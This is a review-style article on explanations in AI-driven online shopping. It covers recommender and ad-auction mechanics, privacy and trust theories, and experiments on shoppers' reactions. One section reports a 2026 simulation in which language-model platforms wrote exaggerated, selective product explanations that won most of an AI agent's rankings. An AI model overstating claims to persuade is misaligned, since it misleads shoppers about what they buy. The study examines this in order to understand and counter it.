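# Transparency in AI-driven online shopping: how explanations affect trust, privacy concerns and buying

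## How online shops choose what to show, and what they can explain

Transparency in AI-driven online shopping means letting shoppers find out how a shop's software works, what data it uses or whose interests it serves. Online shops stock far more products than anyone could browse, so they use software to choose which ones each visitor sees. A *recommender system* predicts which items a person will want and arranges the page accordingly. Sellers also pay to have their products placed next to these recommendations. A paid placement is a *targeted ad* when a company chooses it for someone based on data it holds or has inferred about that person.

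An *explanation* is a message that a shop can attach to a recommendation or an ad to give a reason for that particular result. A *data notice* tells shoppers more generally what personal data the shop collects and how the shop uses it. Research on explanations is older than the current wave of AI. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, cite work from 2000 in which Herlocker and colleagues noted that many recommenders didn't show users how they worked. Researchers now also ask whether explanations make people trust a shop, worry about their privacy or buy something they otherwise wouldn't have.

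### How a recommender scores a rain jacket

Suppose a shop sells a rain jacket, and a visitor has recently looked at hiking boots and waterproof trousers. One common way to decide whether to show the jacket is *collaborative filtering*. It starts from a large table in which the shop records ratings, purchases or views, with a row for each shopper and a column for each product. The method doesn't need a description of the jacket.

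*A Survey of Recommender System Techniques and the Ecommerce Domain* (2022) describes the user-based version, in which the software compares this visitor's row with other shoppers' rows and groups the closest matches into a "neighbourhood". If many of the neighbours bought the jacket, it gets a high score.

The item-based version compares columns. Amazon made it well known, and *A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* (2010) outlines the company's 2003 method. The software computes a cosine similarity for every pair of products. With plain purchase records, this is the number of people who bought both products, divided by the square root of the two buyer counts multiplied together. In an invented example, 400 people bought the jacket, 900 bought the boots and 120 bought both, so the similarity is 120 / √(400 × 900), or 0.2. If 225 people bought the trousers and 90 of them also bought the jacket,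 that similarity is 90 / √(400 × 225), or 0.3. The jacket's score for this visitor is the sum of its similarities to the items in the visitor's history, as *A Comprehensive Review on Non-Neural Networks Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes, so here it is 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.5. An umbrella with a similarity of 0.1 to each item would score 0.2 and appear lower down.

Item-based filtering suits big shops because they can do the slow calculations in advance. Amazon computed its table of item similarities offline and only looked values up when a customer arrived. To keep the table small, the software can store only the most similar items for each product, though *recommenderlab* (2022) says this may reduce the quality of recommendations.

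Both versions work poorly for a jacket that nobody has bought yet or a visitor with no history, which is called the cold start problem. Content-based filtering partly solves this by matching properties such as category and price, and *User-click Modelling for Predicting Purchase Intent* (2021) notes that shops use either approach or both. The resulting score also rarely determines the jacket's position by itself, so any one-line explanation of that position leaves out most of the process. *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026), a paper on product search, lists the stages that turn a large pool of candidates into a results page: retrieval, several rounds of filtering, re-ranking, blending, removal of duplicates and layout.

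### How a sponsored placement wins its position

The jacket's maker can also pay for a better spot. On Amazon, the same product can appear twice on one page, once as an ordinary result and once labelled "Sponsored", according to *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025). A better spot is worth paying for. The paper cites a finding that only 23.3% of consumers considered a product in the middle of the results page.

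Sellers usually bid an amount per click, but the highest bid does not automatically win. The platform earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks, so it estimates the expected revenue from showing each ad:

expected revenue per 1,000 showings = 1,000 × bid per click × predicted chance of a click

Suppose a rival jacket's seller bids $1.00 a click and the software predicts a 2% chance of a click. Our jacket's seller bids $0.60, and the predicted chance is 5%. The rival's ad is worth $20 per thousand showings and ours is worth $30, so ours wins despite the lower bid. In a *generalized second-price auction*, the traditional format for such ads, the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the next ad. Our seller therefore pays $0.40 a click, because 1,000 × $0.40 × 5% equals the rival's $20. Some programmes charge only when the item sells. The platform then calculates the ad's value from the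 chance of a sale, the jacket's price and the share of that price the seller has agreed to pay.

The large ad platforms say they rank ads on more than the bid. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists the bid along with quality measures such as the expected click rate, and Meta's *Bidding overview* describes combining the bid with the probability of the result the advertiser wants. In a 2026 account, Amazon says hundreds of thousands of ads may compete for a single search. It cuts these to fewer than a thousand by removing the less relevant ones, then ranks the rest on relevance and bid. Amazon says about 92% of the Sponsored Products ads chosen in 2024 were not the highest bid.

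Amazon published that account to answer a lawsuit, so the figures come from an interested party. On 31 August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued the company over what winning advertisers pay. They allege that Amazon told advertisers it ran second-price auctions but added an undisclosed "soft reserve price", so that by 2024 advertisers paid their own full bid about 80% of the time. Amazon replies that reserve prices are common in the industry, that it described its auctions properly and that nobody pays more than they bid. Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* reports that the FTC and the states also allege that Amazon secretly raised advertising prices by as much as 250%. The case concerns what advertisers knew about the auctions, which shoppers can't see because they are shown only the label.

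The sponsored jacket is a targeted ad if the software uses the visitor's browsing history as well as the search words "rain jacket" to predict the 5% chance of a click. If it uses only the search words, everyone who types them gets the same prediction, and the ad isn't targeted. The label looks the same in both cases.

### Five messages for one jacket

The shop could put any of the following next to the jacket.

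| Message | What the shopper learns | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Item-based: "Similar to the waterproof trousers you viewed" | The shop recorded the view and used it | What "similar" means; the rest of the history; any payment |
| User-based: "People like you bought this jacket" | Other customers' purchases played a part | Who those people are, how they resemble the shopper, whether they kept the jacket |
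| Data-based: "Based on your activity on other sites" | Personal data reached the shop from elsewhere | Which sites, what they passed on, what the shop inferred from it |
| Commercial: "Sponsored" | Somebody paid for the position | The price, and whether personal data affected the choice |
| AR try-on: the jacket drawn over the shopper's camera image, with the note "Size M should sit loosely at the shoulders" | How the jacket may look and fit | Why the shop chose this jacket; what happens to the images and body measurements |

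Several of these reasons can apply at once. A shop may show the jacket because it is sponsored, because it resembles the trousers and because the shopper visited a hiking website. The shop decides which ones to give, so an accurate message can still draw attention away from the reason the shopper would most like to know.

The wording of an explanation is also a poor guide to how the recommendation was made. Amazon produced "Customers who bought this item also bought" from item-to-item similarities in its purchase logs, although the phrase sounds user-based because it mentions customers. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) shows the feature working for an anonymous visitor, since the shop needs to know only which page they have open. "People like you", by contrast, implies that the shop has a profile of the shopper. Designers can often use either phrase for the same recommendation,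 so researchers have tested the two against each other on real customers.

Only the data-based message discloses an *information flow*, the route personal data takes to whoever uses it. The other four messages may depend on the same flow without mentioning it.

*Augmented reality* (AR), which lays computer images over a live camera view, changes what there is to disclose because a virtual try-on needs new data from the shopper's body or surroundings. A fit note helps the shopper decide but does not explain why the shop showed the item. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025), a study of eye-tracking AR devices with participants in the United States and Germany, found that privacy concern varied with the personal attribute the data could reveal. It recommends that manufacturers tell users what their eye movements can reveal and let them limit certain inferences.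 The result may not apply directly to phone cameras, which collect different data from eye-tracking headsets, but a shopper who sees only a fit note cannot judge what else the images could show.

### Reporting a cause, or making a case afterwards

Some explanations report what actually led to a result, while others are added afterwards and make it look reasonable. The message about the trousers can be tested directly by deleting the trousers from the visitor's history and running the recommender again. If the jacket drops out of the list, the trousers helped to put it there. If the jacket stays in place, for instance because the shop is promoting jackets to everybody that week, the message gives a plausible reason that made no difference.

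A *post-hoc explanation* justifies an opaque model's output from its inputs and outputs, or by pointing to similar examples, without showing how the model works inside. Such an explanation need not mislead. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue that even an explanation produced without access to the model can give people something they can act on. Tintarev and Masthoff say that "It is a funny comedy" may help someone decide whether to watch a film, even if the system chose it from other viewers' ratings. Similarly, "Waterproof, with a hood that fits over a helmet" would help a cyclist decide on a jacket by describing it truthfully, without revealing why the shop showed it.

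A sentence of that kind becomes a problem when it is presented as the reason an item was shown. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (Schelenz, Segal and Gal, 2020) defines transparency as disclosure that lets a user understand why and how a system produced a given outcome. It treats hidden influence that subtly persuades people, perhaps against their own stated goals, as manipulation. If a shop shows a jacket because its maker outbid a rival, the label "Chosen for your active lifestyle" does not meet the paper's definition of transparency, even if the shopper hikes every weekend.

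Shopping chatbots make inaccurate explanations harder to police, because a language model can write a fluent reason for anything. *Cleo* (2026), a paper on a shopping chatbot of that name, notes that invented content remains a problem even when a system ties its answers to retrieved documents. It also cites evidence that inaccurate explanations can make a response seem significantly less useful. This gives shops some incentive to be accurate, but only when shoppers notice the errors. Some laws also require platforms to give reasons, but this does not ensure that the reasons are true.

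### Social transparency

The explanations so far all concern the software, the data or the product. In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues proposed that explanations also cover the people who use the system. They define *social transparency* as including the organisational setting in the explanation of an AI's recommendation. In practice, this means showing who did what with the AI's output, when and why. They developed these four elements, the "4W", through workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies.

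The researchers then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems, mostly in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare. Each played a salesperson pricing software for a client. An AI tool recommended $100 and listed the factors behind the figure, such as cost and sales targets. After naming a price, participants saw how many colleagues had received the tool's recommendation and how many had sold at the recommended price. They also saw three colleagues' records, each with a name, job title, date, outcome and comment. One colleague, a director, had sold below cost to keep a customer during the Covid-19 pandemic.

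Participants' average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and 26 of the 29 lowered theirs. Their average confidence in the decision rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. The interviews were not designed to measure effect size, and there was no comparison group. The figures also don't show that the lower price was better, because participants were reacting to records the researchers had written. The interviews do establish that a technically complete explanation left these participants wanting information the model did not have. Participants also foresaw drawbacks, including exposure of colleagues' performance, pressure to follow the group and too many comments to read.

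"People like you bought this jacket" only superficially resembles social transparency. Ehsan and colleagues wanted to show what people had done with an AI's advice, including when they had rejected it, whereas this message reports only purchases, without names, dates, reasons or outcomes. Customer reviews supply some of these details, but reviewers are judging the jacket and may never have seen a recommendation for it. A closer equivalent would be "We recommended this jacket to 200 shoppers last month; 30 bought it and 9 sent it back, most of them because the sleeves were short." A salesperson can also call a colleague whose name is on the screen, but a shopper has no such relationship with other customers, who may well not want a shop to display their reasons for a return.

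The two do share a psychological mechanism. Ehsan and colleagues point out that seeing others' choices triggers mental shortcuts, such as following the majority or people in a similar position. These shortcuts can help or mislead a hesitant buyer, and a message that gives only the number of buyers provides little other information to judge by.

### What researchers measure

Studies of these messages report five main outcomes, four of which exist only in the shopper's mind.

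| Outcome | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Willingness to rely on a shop or its system when doing so could cause one harm | Agreement with statements such as "I would rely on this shop's recommendations" |
| Privacy concern | Worry about how companies collect, infer, share or use personal data | Agreement with statements such as "I worry about what this shop knows about me" |
| Perceived intrusiveness | The feeling that a system has entered a space where nobody invited it | Ratings of a message as invasive or disturbing |
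| Purchase intention | A person's own rating of how likely they are to buy | A question such as "How likely would you be to buy this jacket?" |
| Purchase | A completed order | The shop's sales records |

For the first four, people typically rate several similar statements on a scale, often from 1 to 7, and researchers average the answers. The questions have to distinguish between things that feel alike. In the pricing interviews, one participant became more confident of making the right decision but trusted the AI less, so the answer to a vague question about "confidence" could have shown a gain or a loss. Higher trust is also not always better, because a message that makes people rely more on a poor recommender does them a disservice.

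Purchase intention costs little to collect, so it is common in online experiments, but participants spend no money and often look at a page that the researchers made up. Sales records capture real purchases but don't show why people bought. Amazon, for example, reports that the rate at which customers buy an advertised product after seeing the ad grew by more than 24% between 2021 and 2025, but much else changed over those years. To measure the effect of a single message, a shop has to run a *field experiment*, showing the message to a random share of real customers during normal use and comparing their orders with everyone else's.

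### What an explanation is for

Whether any of these results counts as success depends on the purpose of the explanation. Tintarev and Masthoff distinguish seven aims:

- transparency: explaining how the system works
- scrutability: letting users tell the system it is wrong
- trust: increasing users' confidence in the system
- effectiveness: helping users make good decisions
- persuasiveness: convincing users to try or buy
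- efficiency: helping users decide faster
- satisfaction: making the system easier or more enjoyable to use

Some of these support each other, as when good decisions lead people to trust the system. Others conflict. For example, transparency can lower trust if what users learn about the system makes them doubt it.

The sharpest conflict for a shop is between persuasiveness and effectiveness. Tintarev and Masthoff measure effectiveness with a method from Bilgic and Mooney. A person rates an item after reading the explanation, then tries the item and rates it again. The smaller the gap between the ratings, the more effective the explanation. Suppose a jacket is comfortable but lets water in after an hour. A shopper who reads "A favourite among hikers like you" might rate it 5 out of 5, buy it, get soaked and lower the rating to 2. If the explanation were "Light and comfortable, good for short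 showers", the same shopper might rate it 2 from the start and look for something else. The first explanation does better on purchase intention and sales, even though the second is more effective, with a gap of zero. An explanation can also put someone off a jacket they would have liked. Averaging positive and negative gaps across shoppers would let these two kinds of error cancel out, so the size of each gap matters as well as its direction.

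An explanation may please shoppers without helping them choose. In four studies with films and cameras, Tintarev and Masthoff tailored descriptions to the features each participant cared about. They expected this to help people choose, but it made the descriptions less effective, though it may have made people more satisfied with them. Some of the studies used online reviews as a stand-in for trying the item, while in a further study participants watched the films. Few shopping experiments go that far, since participants would have to use the product, for example by wearing a jacket in the rain. A shop could use returns to learn something about whether its explanations help customers choose, but some customers keep items they regret buying.

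## Why an explanation could win trust or raise privacy worries

Theories differ on whether explanations reassure shoppers or worry them. "Based on your activity on other sites" might reassure a shopper that the shop had a reason for showing a rain jacket, or it might alarm them about how much the shop knows. Most of the theories concern how shoppers react, but an economic model from 2026 also includes the shop's reaction, because a shop that has to reveal how it ranks products may start ranking them differently.

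### Weighing relevance against intrusion

The *privacy calculus* is the idea that people decide whether to give up personal data by weighing the expected benefits against the expected risks. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) traces it to Laufer and Wolfe, who coined the phrase "calculus of behavior", and to Culnan and Armstrong, who described people rationally disclosing data when the benefits seem larger than the risks. Dinev and Hart (2006), in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, tested a version for online shopping using answers from 369 people. Privacy concerns reduced people's intention to provide personal information, but trust in the internet and personal interest could together outweigh those concerns. The result concerns what people expected to do rather than what they did.

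For an explanation, the simplest version is a weighted sum:

change in willingness to buy = (weight on relevance × change in perceived relevance) − (weight on intrusion × change in perceived intrusion)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the message about other sites raises the jacket's perceived relevance by 2 points on a 7-point scale and its perceived intrusiveness by 3 points. Ana mostly wants a good jacket, so she weights relevance at 0.7 and intrusiveness at 0.3. Her willingness to buy changes by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3, or +0.5. Ben weights relevance at 0.4 and intrusiveness at 0.6, so his changes by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3, or −1.0. If the two weights add to 1, the message raises willingness to buy only when the weight on relevance is above 0.6. A shop with two customers like Ana for every one like Ben would measure an average effect of zero, even though the message changed every customer's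 willingness to buy.

In the experiments' terms, relevance and intrusion are *mediators*, the steps through which an explanation has its effect, and the weights are *moderators*, conditions that change the effect's size or direction. A researcher who chooses the weights after seeing the results can make the calculus fit any outcome, so testing it requires measuring the weights beforehand.

People may also weigh these benefits and risks poorly. *Text-Based Personas* cites research showing that people have limited capacity to work out privacy decisions and favour an immediate benefit over a distant, vague risk. An explanation might partly correct for this by making the use of data vivid at the moment of choice. But the privacy calculus was meant for someone deciding whether to hand over data, whereas a shopper reading "Based on your activity on other sites" learns that the data has already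 been shared. The shopper can still decide whether to click, buy or come back.

### Whether the data belonged there

Under the privacy calculus, enough relevance can make up for any amount of intrusion. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum instead argued, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), that gathering and sharing information should suit the context and follow its norms. A patient expects a doctor to know about a diagnosis and share it with a specialist, but doesn't expect an employer to hear of it. Privacy in this sense means that information flows appropriately, rather than that it is secret or under the person's control.

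*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists the five things that describe a data flow: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of data and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the data moves. The best-known condition is "with consent"; others include "with notice" and "reciprocally". The table applies the list to two invented ways an outdoor shop might come to recommend the same rain jacket.

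| | Browsing in the shop | Purchase at a pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The shopper | The shopper |
| Sender | The shopper, by looking at products | An online pharmacy |
| Recipient | The outdoor shop | The outdoor shop |
| Data type | A view of waterproof trousers | A purchase of cough medicine |
| Transmission principle | The shopper is using the shop's own site | The pharmacy sells the record under terms the shopper never read |

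Even if the jacket is equally useful in both cases, contextual integrity predicts a worse reaction to a message that discloses the pharmacy route, because health information has moved into a setting with different norms. In a similar example from *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a user mentions a medical matter to an AI assistant with a long memory while seeking health advice, and the assistant later uses it when drafting an email to a colleague. Researchers can test the idea by varying which information flow the message discloses while keeping the ad the same, as experiments on ad explanations have done.

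The theory also implies that a rise in privacy concern is not always a bad result. If the pharmacy's sale of the data was inappropriate, it was inappropriate before the shop disclosed it, and shoppers would have good reason to be more concerned once they knew. A shop that stayed silent would avoid that concern, but the sale would still be inappropriate.

Contextual integrity is hard to apply to some of the data that online shops use most. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) objects that the theory covers data with an obvious meaning, such as a person's age, but not fine-grained browsing records or facts that software infers from other data. Nissenbaum herself noted in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) that bare GPS coordinates seem to have no meaning and so escape the theory's privacy norms. A recommender's inputs are largely of this kind. An explanation that translates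 a string of clicks into "You seem to be planning a hiking trip" gives the data a meaning, and may be what first leads a shopper to judge whether the data flow is appropriate.

*What's Privacy Good for?* also objects that a theory based on norms cannot condemn a practice that has become normal. If every shop tracks visitors across websites for long enough, shoppers may come to expect it. If their concern then fell, it would be hard to tell using the theory whether they had accepted the practice or merely got used to it.

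Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (2025) proposes a shopping assistant that starts from the norms of the context and then learns how each user weighs usefulness against risk. This seems sensible for design, but it makes the theories harder to tell apart, because in a combined model either a broken norm or a heavy weight on risk could explain any bad reaction.

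### Seeing the message as a sales tactic

Shoppers also know that shops want to sell them things. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics, along with their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. A shopper who reads "Chosen for your active lifestyle" and thinks "they say that to everyone" is using this knowledge.

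The usual prediction is that people discount a message once they see it as a tactic. Even a shopper who is happy for the shop to use their browsing history could disbelieve its explanation. The effect should be strongest for messages that sound like advertising and weaker for an explanation that mentions a drawback, since "The sleeves run short" does not look like an attempt to sell a jacket. Friestad and Wright's model also covers how people use selling attempts to refine their opinions of both the product and the seller, so a clumsy explanation could lower a shopper's opinion of the shop without changing their opinion of the jacket.

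Shoppers can't make allowances for a persuasion tactic they don't notice. This is one reason some philosophers worry about transparency itself. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that showing people the factors behind an algorithm's output can be manipulative. Klenk favours an "indifference view", on which, roughly, manipulators choose a message because it works and don't care whether it gives the other person good reasons. A shop that tested ten explanations and chose one solely because it produced the highest sales would fit that description, even though all ten were accurate.

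### Trust that matches the system

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what a system can do. Researchers who study reliance on automation aim for calibrated trust, and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) holds explanations to the same standard. A good explanation of a bad recommender should therefore make people trust the recommender less.

Suppose shoppers trust two recommenders as if each were right 6 times in 10, when one is right 8 times in 10 and the other 3 times. If explanations made trust match each recommender's accuracy exactly, average trust would fall from 6 to 5.5. In a study that reported only the average, the explanations would appear to have failed.

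Explanations may help people calibrate their trust in AI. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) reviews several ways an explanation could build trust, including shared understanding and the chance to check a system's reasoning. It adds that causation may also run the other way, because people may need to trust a system precisely when its workings are hard to explain. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier work in which showing people where and why an AI might fail improved their decisions about relying on it more than generic accounts of its reasoning did. In its own study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

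The rival prediction is that people barely read what an explanation says. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) quotes a study which found that people took explanations as "a general signal of competence", so that their mere presence could raise trust and cause overreliance. When the AI in that study was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they trusted and liked least. If this prediction is right, "Similar to the trousers you viewed" would raise trust in both recommenders, including the one that is usually wrong, and a reason with no content might raise it nearly as much.

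Ventura and colleagues tested calibration directly, though with medical images. Each of 418 people in the UK received one of five introductions to an AI system, then judged 15 of its predictions about skin lesions. One introduction warned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the AI's answer. Only this warning reliably affected calibration, and only in ratings of individual predictions. Seeing more cases didn't steadily improve calibration. Participants also had trouble separating their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy. This suggests that similar questions in a shopping survey may all measure one general impression. Shoppers have less at stake than someone checking a mole, and they get feedback only on what they buy, so calibration may be even harder for them.

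### When the platform can change its ranking

These theories take the recommendation as given. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) lets the platform respond to transparency as well. In its model, the platform sells two products, which could be two jackets. Jacket B is familiar and worth 0.5 to every shopper. Jacket A is new and more profitable for the platform, and it is worth 1 to the shoppers it suits and nothing to the rest. Shoppers don't know whether A suits them, but the platform has enough data to tell.

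1. The platform chooses a rule for which jacket to show first, depending on whether A suits the shopper.
2. A shopper arrives. If the algorithm is transparent, the shopper knows the rule. If it is opaque, the shopper can only guess.
3. The platform applies the rule, and the shopper sees one jacket. If it is A, the reviews and description may settle whether it suits.
4. The shopper buys that jacket or spends effort on looking at the other one, then buys whichever seems better.

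Some shoppers, the *captives*, have no time to look further and always buy what they see first. The others, the *searchers*, look further when it seems worth the effort.

When shoppers cannot see how an algorithm ranks products, the platform can steer them towards product A but cannot persuade them that it suits them. If shoppers took A's top position as a sign that it suited them, the platform could put A first for everyone without anyone noticing. In the platform's preferred outcome, A always comes first, so a sensible shopper learns nothing from its position. If shoppers are fairly optimistic about A to begin with, there are also outcomes in which they read the top position as bad news about A, and these earn the platform less. Boleslavsky and colleagues point out that a non-binding norm against personalised ordering would help the platform avoid these outcomes. A promise not to use personal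 data in a ranking could therefore benefit the platform as well as shoppers' privacy.

When the algorithm is transparent, the platform can change what shoppers infer from a product's position by changing the ranking rule. It can show B first to some of the shoppers A doesn't suit, giving up those sales. Everyone who still sees A first then has more reason to think A suits them.

As an example, with invented numbers that meet the model's conditions, suppose there are 1,800 shoppers, a third of them captives. Looking at the second jacket costs a searcher 0.2, and A's product page lets one reader in five tell whether the jacket suits them. A suits 360 shoppers, or 20%.

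If the rule is opaque, A comes first for everyone and all 600 captives buy it. Searchers value A at 0.2 on average and B at 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3, so most of them move on to B. Only the 48 searchers whose doubts the page resolves in A's favour buy A, which brings its total sales to 648.

If the rule is transparent, the platform shows A first to all 360 shoppers it suits and to 840 of the 1,440 it doesn't. A shopper who sees A first now has a 30% chance (360 in 1,200) that it suits them. That makes A worth 0.3, just enough to stop a searcher from looking further, because the model breaks ties in the platform's favour. The other 600 shoppers see B first, correctly conclude that A is wrong for them and buy B without searching. Sales of A rise to 1,088, and both kinds of shopper gain, because some see the better jacket straight away.

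The result is worse if A suits only 10% of shoppers. To make A's top position persuasive, the platform would have to show B first to two thirds of its shoppers, so it uses B's top position as a hint that A is better instead. It shows A first to 1,530 shoppers, none of whom it suits, and the captives among them buy it anyway. The remaining 270 see B first, and A suits 180 of them. The searchers among these work out that A is probably the better jacket and look for it. Captives lose because they cannot act on the hint. Searchers gain slightly, but they would lose too if more than about 47% of readers could tell from A's page whether it suited them, since the hint would then add little to what they could find out themselves.

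With these numbers, the platform switches from the reversed ordering to the helpful one when A suits about 13% of shoppers. When A suits 30% or more, the platform always shows A first, as it does in its preferred outcome under opacity.

Boleslavsky and colleagues also consider a platform that can send a separate message recommending a product. Written explanations in a shop look more like this message than like the ordering. In the 20% example, the platform would recommend A to the same 1,200 shoppers and B to the other 600, while showing A first to all 1,800. The 200 captives who read that B is better still buy A. The table compares the three arrangements, and its values to shoppers are averages after search costs.

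| Share A suits | What shoppers understand | Sales of A | Value to a captive | Value to a searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nothing about the rule | 648 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 20% | The ordering | 1,088 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 20% | The ordering and a separate recommendation | 1,288 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10% | Nothing about the rule | 624 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 10% | The ordering | 678 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 10% | The ordering and a separate recommendation | 944 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

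Jacket sales are highest with the separate message, and shoppers are exactly as well off as under opacity. As a remedy, Boleslavsky and colleagues suggest requiring a platform to make any product it recommends easy to inspect and buy, so that it cannot recommend one jacket while displaying another.

The model's shoppers understand the rule completely, know what the platform wants and draw the correct conclusions. They have, in effect, perfect persuasion knowledge, but the platform still persuades them because the position carries real information. Actual shoppers who read a line about "relevance and other factors" will understand far less. In the model, the platform also knows exactly whom A suits, and shoppers don't mind how it found out. The results show that transparency can harm some fully rational shoppers, but not how often it does so in real shops.

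### Competing explanations in a simulated market

Shoppers may soon let software compare products for them. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which an AI agent takes a shopper's request to several platforms. Each platform offers one product with an explanation of one to three sentences. The agent ranks the offers and shows the shopper a shortlist of three, and the shopper buys one or none. Language models acted as the shoppers, the agent and the platforms. The requests were based on Amazon customers' review histories for musical instruments, video games and sports equipment.

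The six platforms followed three policies for writing explanations, with two platforms assigned to each. Those under the strict policy kept to the evidence and mentioned relevant limitations. Those under the balanced policy gave the main benefit and, where relevant, a drawback. Those under the exaggerating policy wrote confidently and selectively, and could play down problems. No platform could invent facts about a product.

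Platforms that exaggerated their explanations made a third of the offers but took 73–78% of the first places, depending on the product category. In separate markets where every platform followed the same policy, the total purchase rate was about 10 percentage points higher under exaggeration than under the strict policy. Exaggeration had a larger advantage when platforms had identical catalogues, winning 97.5% of the contests in which platforms with different policies had offered the top-ranked product.

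Hong and colleagues then gave the agent a memory. After each purchase, a simulated customer wrote a review, and the software recorded whether the platform's claims were accurate, regardless of whether the customer was happy. In one case, a platform recommended a guitar speaker but warned that it was really a bass speaker and might sound different. The customer returned it for that reason, but the platform still received a high reliability mark. With this memory, exaggeration's share of first places fell to 36–41%.

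The memory improved purchases less than it improved rankings. The researchers measured purchases by how often the simulated shopper bought the product that the real Amazon customer later rated at least four stars. The memory raised this rate by 5.8 points in the market with all three policies, and by 2.3 to 3.6 points in markets that paired exaggeration with one other policy.

The results pointed in the same direction when other language models did the judging, but their size varied a lot. In sports equipment, without the memory, exaggeration took 45.7% of first places with one model and 78.1% with another. Models that differ this much can't simply stand in for people. A human shopper might recognise the sales talk and discount it, or might be more easily impressed.

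The memory also succeeded partly because of the instructions given to the simulated reviewers. Hong and colleagues told them to treat the explanation as part of what they had expected and to mention any shortfall, but to accept limitations that the platform had disclosed. Exaggeration was therefore likely to lead to a worse record. Real buyers often forget what the page said, blame the product or never write a review. The simulated platforms also never changed their policies in response. The simulation shows how a ranking agent can reward overstatement when it doesn't check past claims, but it does not measure privacy concern and cannot show whether people would trust or resent the explanations.

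### Predictions that data could separate

- If the privacy calculus is right, people who say beforehand that they care most about relevance should respond better to a data-based explanation than people who care most about intrusion. A better recommendation should also make up for a more intrusive message.
- If contextual integrity is right, a message that discloses data from another website should do worse than one that discloses browsing in the same shop, even when both recommendations are equally useful. Making the recommendation more useful should not close the gap.
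- Persuasion knowledge implies that explanations lose their effect when shoppers think about the shop's motive, whatever data the shop used. Promotional wording should suffer most.
- Calibrated trust requires trust to rise for a good recommender and fall for a poor one. If people merely take explanations as a sign of competence, trust should rise for both, and an empty reason should work almost as well as a real one.
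- The steering model implies that platforms will reorder their products once shoppers understand the ranking, and that shoppers in a hurry will sometimes lose while others gain. An experiment that changes only the message and keeps the ranking fixed cannot detect this.
- If the simulated market resembles real ones, exaggerated explanations should win more first purchases than candid ones. They should lose the advantage only where shoppers or their software compare earlier claims with what arrived.

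## Online experiments on written explanations of recommendations

Researchers usually test written explanations with an online questionnaire rather than in a working shop. For the rain jacket, the experiment might run as follows:

1. A recruitment platform, such as Prolific or China's Credamo, sends paid participants to the questionnaire.
2. Participants read that they need a rain jacket and are browsing an online shop.
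3. Software chooses at random which version of the page each person sees. One version only recommends the jacket, while the other adds "because you viewed waterproof trousers".
4. Participants rate how transparent the shop seemed. This *manipulation check* shows whether they noticed the difference between the pages. An extra question catches people who aren't reading.
5. They then rate statements about trust, purchase intention and so on, and the researchers compare the groups' averages.

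Participants are randomly assigned to see an explanation or not, so if the groups' averages differ by more than chance would produce, the explanation is the likely cause. It is harder to show why the explanation worked. Researchers often propose a mediator, an intermediate step such as finding the system effective, but they can't assign it at random. They measure it in the same questionnaire as trust, and someone who gives generous ratings will tend to score both effectiveness and trust highly even if neither affects the other.

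Some studies report differences in points on the rating scale, and others in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium.

### Explanations compared with none

*The Effects of E-Commerce Recommendation System Transparency on Consumer Trust* (2024) reports an experiment with 500 people in China, run through Credamo in April and May 2022. Each participant read one of four short descriptions of an online shopping trip. The recommender was either transparent or opaque, and the product was either a Bluetooth headset, which buyers can judge from its specifications, or a T-shirt, which is more a matter of taste.

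On a 7-point scale, participants rated the transparency of the opaque system at about 1.8 and the transparent one at about 5.6. Transparency raised trust by 0.76 points for the headset and 0.87 for the T-shirt. The researchers traced this effect through two mediators. One was how effective people thought the recommender was, and the other was their discomfort, meaning a sense of being overwhelmed by the technology and not in control of it. Each mediator's contribution to trust is transparency's effect on the mediator multiplied by the mediator's effect on trust.

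| | Headset | T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perceived effectiveness | +1.12 | +1.17 |
| Change in trust per point of effectiveness | +0.53 | +0.48 |
| **Trust gained through effectiveness** | **+0.60** | **+0.56** |
| Change in discomfort | −1.07 | −1.11 |
| Change in trust per point of discomfort | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| **Trust gained through discomfort** | **+0.19** | **+0.34** |

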